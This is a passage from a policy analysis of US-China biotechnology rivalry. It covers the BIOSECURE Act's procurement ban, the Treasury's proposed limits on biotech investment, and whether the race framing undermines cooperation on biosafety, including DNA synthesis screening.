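Ropes & Gray says companies on the Section 1260H list do not get these rights, but Hogan Lovells describes the 90-day period without that exception. Any listed company can ask OMB to remove it, and OMB must answer within 90 days. That right is of little use to BGI while the Pentagon keeps it on the Section 1260H list, because BGI is clearly a biotechnology company.

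According to Hogan Lovells, the shortcut exists because the Pentagon has in effect already found these companies to be agents of a foreign adversary and a security risk. The WuXi AppTec ruling weakens that reasoning. A listed company can go to court or ask the Pentagon to reconsider, but the Act doesn't require OMB to check the Pentagon's evidence.

Jeremy Levin, a prominent American biotechnology executive, objected to the new text for a different reason. In European Biotechnology's *Trump administration tables new version of BIOSECURE Act*, he argued that replacing named targets with an OMB list "opens the door to broader, changeable restrictions". A drugmaker signing a ten-year manufacturing contract can't know which companies will be on the list in the contract's fifth year. The 2024 bill would also have let officials add companies, but it named those most likely to face a ban.

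Congress did more to address the fear of disrupted drug supply. The 2024 text already let agencies waive the ban case by case and exempted products that a listed company no longer makes (House Rules Committee, 2024). An August 2025 amendment by Representative John Moolenaar offered an emergency waiver that needed OMB's approval (House Rules Committee, 2025). The final Act simply exempts medical supplies bought in direct response to a declared public health emergency.

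Legislators also softened the bill in late 2025. The Senate's October text applied to a contractor that "knows or has reason to believe" it is using a listed supplier, whereas the final Act requires actual knowledge. The protection for existing contracts now clearly covers the customers of every listed company. Ordinary waivers still last only one year, with a single 180-day extension, so a drugmaker that needs several years to validate a new factory could not rely on a waiver. It would need the protection for existing contracts, which contractors can prolong by exercising options they have already negotiated, according to Werner and colleagues.

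These changes address most of the concern about sudden shortages. But the emergency exemption, which allows purchases from China, wouldn't help in the commission's Taiwan scenario because China would have stopped selling.

### Investment: from chips to medicines

American controls on outbound investment began with technologies other than biotechnology. In August 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14105, which told the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum computing and artificial intelligence. The rules, which took effect in January 2025, require investors to notify the Treasury of some deals and forbid others. The Treasury received roughly 100 notifications in about 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

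Congress wrote the programme into law in the same defence act that contains BIOSECURE. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act lists five sectors, which do not include biotechnology. But the Treasury secretary can add technologies after consulting Congress and inviting public comment, according to the department's announcement, *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue the new rules (Steptoe, *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*).

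Legislators did not want to leave the decision on biotechnology to the Treasury. Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, called in 2026 for a ban on biotechnology investment. On 6 August, Senators Pete Ricketts and Elissa Slotkin introduced the Biotech Investment National Security Act (Bergeson, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent "Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China"*, 2026). Their bill would add biotechnology to the COINS Act and extend reviews to licensing deals (KVIA, *If Congress starts reviewing licensing deals, diligence gets a documentation problem*, 2026). On 22 October, the Treasury proposed adding biotechnology on its own authority. The proposal is open for comment until 7 December and is not yet binding.

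### What the Treasury would forbid

The proposal would forbid certain investments in Chinese companies that develop, engineer or use a biological system to make or modify any of the following:

- dangerous pathogens and toxins
- explosives, propellants and the chemicals that go into them
- new high-performance materials, such as coatings that repair themselves
- medicines, including vaccines, blood products, allergy treatments, and cell and gene therapies
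- biofuels

The proposal would also forbid investment in companies that develop brain-computer interfaces or make biomanufacturing equipment, among other tools. It lists small-molecule drugs, which include most ordinary pills, but it also refers to a biological system. Chemists make many drugs without living cells, and a company that makes small-molecule drugs this way could argue that it isn't covered because it uses no biological system. If the Treasury means to cover the whole drug industry, it should say so in the final rule.

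The proposal covers buying shares, some lending and entering joint ventures, but it doesn't list licensing. Owens and Bettelheim (2026), in *New scrutiny for China biotech deals*, quote an analyst who expects licensing to be "largely OK". An American drugmaker could therefore still pay a Chinese company for the rights to a drug, as long as it didn't take a stake in the company.

According to *US targets Chinese biotech investment, but licensing deals remain exempt* (Barrie, 2026), "NewCo" deals are among those the proposal would discourage. In such a deal, a Chinese developer typically puts the foreign rights to a drug into a new company outside China, and foreign investors buy shares in it. Discouraging these deals is an odd way to reduce dependence on China, because they can put a Chinese discovery under partly American ownership. The Treasury could reply that the Chinese developer often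 keeps a stake and gains money and expertise, but the proposal exempts licensing deals, which also send money to Chinese developers.

### Further than the commission asked

In recommendation 3.3a, the commission wanted the government to require notification first and collect data for a year before considering whether to prohibit anything. The Treasury proposes to go straight to prohibition. The notifications it has received so far concern semiconductors and artificial intelligence, so they provide no data on biotechnology.

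Even so, the commission's executive director, Caitlin Frazer, called the proposal "a prudent step" that fits the commission's goals. One argument for skipping the first stage is that a year of notifications would use up much of the time the commission believes is left, and would not stop any investment in the meantime. Waiting for data would be hard to defend for pathogens and explosives. For medicines, the commission's original sequence looks better, since nobody has shown how much American investment adds to Chinese drug development or how readily other investors would replace it.

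The Treasury's reasons are similarly uneven. It worries about biological weapons, brain-computer interfaces used for surveillance, and supply chains that depend too heavily on one country. Weapons and surveillance fit the COINS Act's stated concern with foreign militaries, surveillance states and human rights abuses. Dependence on Chinese medicines is a real problem, but a ban on buying shares in Chinese vaccine companies does not add vaccine manufacturing capacity in the United States. The Treasury concedes that the restrictions could backfire if they lead to "significant public health risks" or harm American companies.

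Moolenaar defended the proposal largely on industrial grounds. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026), he called it a step towards medicines "researched, developed, and made in America" and complained that American laboratories were standing empty. In November his committee published its own biotechnology report, then announced private-sector support in its *Endorsements Roll In for Select Committee's Biotech Policy Recommendations* (2026). Such endorsements were to be expected, since some companies stand to gain from less Chinese competition.

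Other parts of the industry were wary. John Crowley, head of the main trade group, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, agreed that biotechnology is strategic but said "we cannot restrict our way to success". He warned that an overly broad rule could weaken American companies. The Council for Innovation Promotion, which campaigns for strong patents, also supported the security aim but raised concerns about unintended harm to American innovation (C4IP, 2026).

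Under the proposed investment controls, Chinese drugmakers would lose some of the deal structures they use to bring experimental medicines to market abroad, according to China Economic Review's *US Treasury considers investment controls on Chinese biotech* (2026). A week after the proposal, the state-run China Daily published a column titled *Washington weaponizing blacklist by targeting biotech* (2026). "Blacklist" describes the Section 1260H and OMB lists better than it describes the investment proposal, which would apply to a Chinese vaccine maker whether or not anyone had accused it of wrongdoing. That breadth gives Chinese critics their best argument, because it is hard to explain why an allergy treatment threatens American security.

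The Treasury could answer much of this criticism without abandoning the rule. A separate clause in its proposal forbids any investment in a company on either list if the deal would otherwise require only notification. If the final rule required notification of investments in ordinary medicines instead of prohibiting them, that clause would still bar American investment in companies on the lists, while the Treasury gathered the data that the commission had asked for.

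## Whether the race framing crowds out cooperation on safety

The commission's exception for work with China "where prudent" appears in the last of its four principles for action, which covers international standards for biosafety (preventing accidental exposure to dangerous organisms or their release) and biosecurity (preventing their theft or deliberate misuse). The commission reasoned that better standards could help prevent biological threats "regardless of their origin".

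An exception for cooperation on safety may not survive inside a programme built on rivalry. Rivalry could damage safety by cutting off contacts, rewarding haste, making defensive research look like weapons work, and frightening scientists away from joint projects. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others, and much of it predates the commission's report.

### From principle to recommendations

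The commission's programme does address safety at home. In recommendation 4.4a, the commission proposes a single federal body, preferably in the Commerce Department, to take over biosafety and biosecurity rules now scattered across many agencies. The body would license high-containment laboratories, enforce checks on orders for synthetic genes and run a no-blame system for reporting safety problems. The commission budgets $1.04 billion for it, the fourth-largest sum in the report.

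Cooperation abroad gets far less attention. Working with "the international community" is the last of the body's five tasks, and the commission gives it one sentence, which doesn't mention China. In recommendation 6.2a, on international standards, the commission presents China as a threat. It notes that China takes part in 200 more technical committees of the International Organization for Standardization than the United States does, and warns against "allowing China to dominate the conversation". It wants larger American delegations, which would meet Chinese delegates more often, but mainly to compete with them for influence.

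Appendix G comes closest to offering a channel for cooperation with China on safety. It suggests technical working groups in which regulators from different countries exchange information, and it recommends more work through the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, to which China belongs. But these measures are meant to get biotechnology products approved abroad sooner, and the appendix doesn't cover laboratory accidents or misuse. An American official who wanted to approach Beijing about safety could cite the principle on page 10, but would find no office, budget or procedure for making the approach.

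### Closed contacts

Scott Moore and Abigail Coplin argued in ChinaFile in 2022 that Washington was answering China's rise in biotechnology with "panic and punitive measures". They were writing about scientific progress, but their argument also applies to safety. When officials restrict exchanges to protect technology, researchers in the two countries lose touch and don't know whom to contact when an outbreak or accident happens.

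The United States has restricted scientific cooperation with China. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement for five years, but narrowed it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, barred institutions in China from its controlled-access databases, which hold genetic and health data on research participants. A month later President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding research in China that could make pathogens more dangerous.

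All three are hard to blame on the commission. The science agreement came four months before the commission's report. The NIH's decision came days before the report and followed a data-security policy that began under President Biden, although the commission's recommendation 4.2a, on keeping bulk biological data from China, has a similar aim. Trump's order came after the report but owed much more to the suspicion that COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident in Wuhan.

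That order is also a safety measure, since it aims to prevent risky experiments. Its drawback is that a government that stops paying loses the leverage to demand safety standards and records. That leverage had worked badly, however, as the Wuhan Institute of Virology never handed over laboratory records that the NIH had requested.

The US and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss artificial intelligence (AI), which could make dangerous pathogens easier to design. According to Tech Policy Press, unofficial discussions that began in 2019 helped prepare the meeting, but the governments did not follow it up. During President Xi's state visit in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

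The official talks lapsed before the commission published its report and resumed nine months after Congress passed the BIOSECURE Act. The timing supports the defenders' simplest reply, that a procurement ban does not forbid anyone to talk about safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's role also supports it. Less than three weeks after his department proposed its biotechnology investment rules, he told a New York audience that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

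There are also selfish reasons to talk. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials believe such talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably hopes to learn the same about Washington, which may limit what either side reveals.

The agreement still has little detail. The sentences announcing it, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refer to "risks and benefits" and don't mention biology. The next meeting was due in November and had not taken place by the 17th. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

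### Speed over caution

Jack Goldsmith, a specialist in AI governance at the University of Technology Sydney, makes the crowding-out argument about AI. In a policy brief for the Pacific Forum, he wrote that amid the race for primacy, the risk that openly released models will speed up work on biological weapons "remains largely neglected". The usual reasoning is that a developer who stops to test a product falls behind a rival who doesn't, so both test less than they would like. A biotechnology company with a Chinese competitor could face the same pressure.

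The commission uses the race with China to argue for better oversight, and it makes a sensible case for writing the rules before a scare. Early genetic engineers paused their own research and spent years working out safety rules with the government. The commission argues that each unplanned halt wastes time and money and erodes public trust, and that the United States must not govern biotechnology in "stops and starts" while China is advancing quickly.

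The commission's plan to house the new body in the Commerce Department is less reassuring. The commission chose the department partly for its "culture of promoting innovation", but the body would also license laboratories and enforce rules against them. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because the two jobs conflicted.

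Gene synthesis screening is one test of whether haste is the problem. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by comparing each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and by checking who the customer is. Neither the United States nor China requires this by law. ChinaTalk argues that screening can hardly affect the race, because ordering DNA takes days while developing a drug takes years, and because firms with about 80% of the world's synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily.

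Even so, the Trump administration scrapped the existing American screening framework in 2025 and promised a stronger one, which it had not delivered by the late summer of 2026. ChinaTalk's explanation is that biosecurity "largely fell off their radar". Fear of falling behind China doesn't explain the lapse well, since the people most worried about the race are pushing for more caution on this issue. The commission supports a Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would make screening compulsory.

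The haste argument is stronger on the Chinese side. ChinaTalk reports that leading Chinese AI models match Western ones on tests of biological knowledge that someone could misuse, but have much weaker safeguards. The reason could be pressure to catch up, or equally a preference for releasing models openly, since users can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

### Defensive research and suspicion

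In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look like threats to another, which then takes precautions of its own. Biology is unusually prone to it. Scientists who develop a vaccine or a detector often have to work with the pathogen itself, and the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, allows this for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same experiment can therefore be legal or illegal depending on its purpose, and the treaty has no inspectors to check. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001.

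Each government has publicly voiced suspicions about the other's biological research. In its yearly reports on treaty compliance, the State Department has raised concerns about research at Chinese military medical institutes. It has also said it can't tell whether China eliminated the biological weapons programme that the United States believes it once had. The department accuses Russia of having such a programme now, but has not gone that far with China. Beijing denies any violation. Chinese officials have demanded answers about the US Army's laboratories at Fort Detrick and repeated Russian claims about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine.

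The commission inherited these suspicions and expressed them more strongly. In its report, NSCEB wrote that it "has every reason to believe" that the Chinese Communist Party will weaponise biotechnology. The same report has a chapter on spreading biotechnology throughout the American armed forces. A Chinese official reading it could easily conclude that the United States intends to weaponise biotechnology too, but there is no public evidence that the report changed any Chinese programme.

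Defenders can fairly answer that the suspicion may be correct. If China might be running a weapons programme, an American laboratory should be careful about sharing methods for handling or modifying pathogens with Chinese military institutes. But that is no reason to avoid discussing with China how to stop a terrorist from buying DNA. This shared danger is growing. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) finds that biological capabilities once limited to state programmes are increasingly within reach of others, as AI improves and DNA synthesis gets cheaper.

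### Scientists who stay away

Rivalry can also end joint work that no rule forbids. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. It also led to charges against academics, often for failing to disclose Chinese funding or positions, and several of these cases failed. The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in 2021 and 2022 and found that roughly two-thirds worried about collaborating with China.

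The survey is direct evidence of fear, but people can worry about a collaboration without abandoning it. It covers science in general, so it doesn't show how many biosafety projects were lost, and it finished three years before the commission reported. The commission seems to have understood the danger, since it wants stricter vetting of foreign researchers but says that vetting must not discourage them from coming. Its language works against that advice, because a young American virologist who reads that China is bent on weaponising biology has a good reason to choose a co-author outside China.

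### What can survive commercial separation

A joint drug venture does not by itself make laboratories safer, and two countries can agree on safety rules without investing in each other's companies. People on both sides of the argument tend to treat these two kinds of cooperation as one. In June 2026 the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily wrote in *Unwise to Restrict Investment in China's Biotech Sector* that China and the United States share a responsibility to work together for global public health. Its examples were all commercial, such as a drug partnership between Bristol Myers Squibb and Hengrui Pharma worth up to $15.2 billion. On the American side, Rostoum (2026), in *Allies in Innovation*, looks to Europe for partners, to keep China from "irreversible dominance".

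Shared norms are the form of cooperation that depends least on trade. In 2021 Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and a global network of science academies published the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles for scientists' codes of conduct. American tariffs and technology restrictions against China were in force at the time. The guidelines carry no penalties, so their effect depends on the institutions that adopt them.

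Unofficial talks have continued since the commission's report. American and Chinese experts met in Beijing in November 2025, in a dialogue organised by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. In February 2026, two months after the BIOSECURE Act became law, the two organisations issued a joint statement with seven priorities. They called for compulsory gene synthesis screening and joint standards for research that could serve hostile as well as peaceful ends. They also agreed that nobody should ever create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Neither government signed the statement, which focuses on misuse by "non-state actors" and so avoids the two countries' dispute over each other's military research.

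Screening of DNA synthesis orders can continue even if the American and Chinese biotechnology sectors separate, because each government can require it of its own companies. ChinaTalk distinguishes "contingent" cooperation, such as arms control, in which a side that keeps its promise loses if the other cheats, from "demonstrated" cooperation, in which each side does something it wants to do anyway and shows the other that it has done so. Screening is demonstrated cooperation, and the commission's proposed safety body could enforce it in the United States without any channel to Beijing. Screening in China also matters a great deal, because China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers and a customer refused in one country could try another.

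A BGI subsidiary has belonged since 2017 to an industry group whose members promise to screen orders. The BIOSECURE Act does not stop American companies from belonging to the same group as BGI. It may still weaken cooperation indirectly, because a Chinese company with fewer American customers has less reason to meet American expectations. A buyer who orders harmless-looking fragments from several companies in different countries is harder to catch. Providers or governments would have to share information about suspicious orders, which requires much more trust.

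Trust matters most for reporting incidents, and the best example for defenders of the race framing comes from the start of the coronavirus pandemic. Several Chinese laboratories had decoded the new virus's genome more than a week before a team in Shanghai published it on 11 January 2020. The next day the authorities closed the team's laboratory for "rectification". Decades of scientific exchange had not made China candid about the outbreak. Critics can reply that Washington had cut its disease-control staff in Beijing by more than two-thirds in the preceding years, so it had fewer people to hear a warning. But officials who want to hide an embarrassing outbreak will do so whether or not Americans buy Chinese drugs. ChinaTalk therefore suggests starting modestly, with each country publishing screening totals and dealing privately with the customers it flags.

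Specialists disagree about how far official talks could go. In a survey published by ChinaTalk, one of the topics that best combined value and feasibility was reducing the risk that AI helps someone build biological or other mass-casualty weapons. Yet experts on US–China relations thought productive dialogue was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and fixing flaws in open-source software. Participants in unofficial talks were more hopeful. They know the Chinese side better, but people who spend years on a dialogue are also likely to believe it can work.

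Separation damages joint laboratory research more than other forms of cooperation, because such research needs shared samples, data and money. The 2025 restrictions already limit data and funding, and the procurement ban will add more obstacles. Some biosafety specialists would welcome obstacles to experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The loss is harder to justify for influenza tracking or vaccine testing, and neither the commission nor its critics have estimated how large it is.
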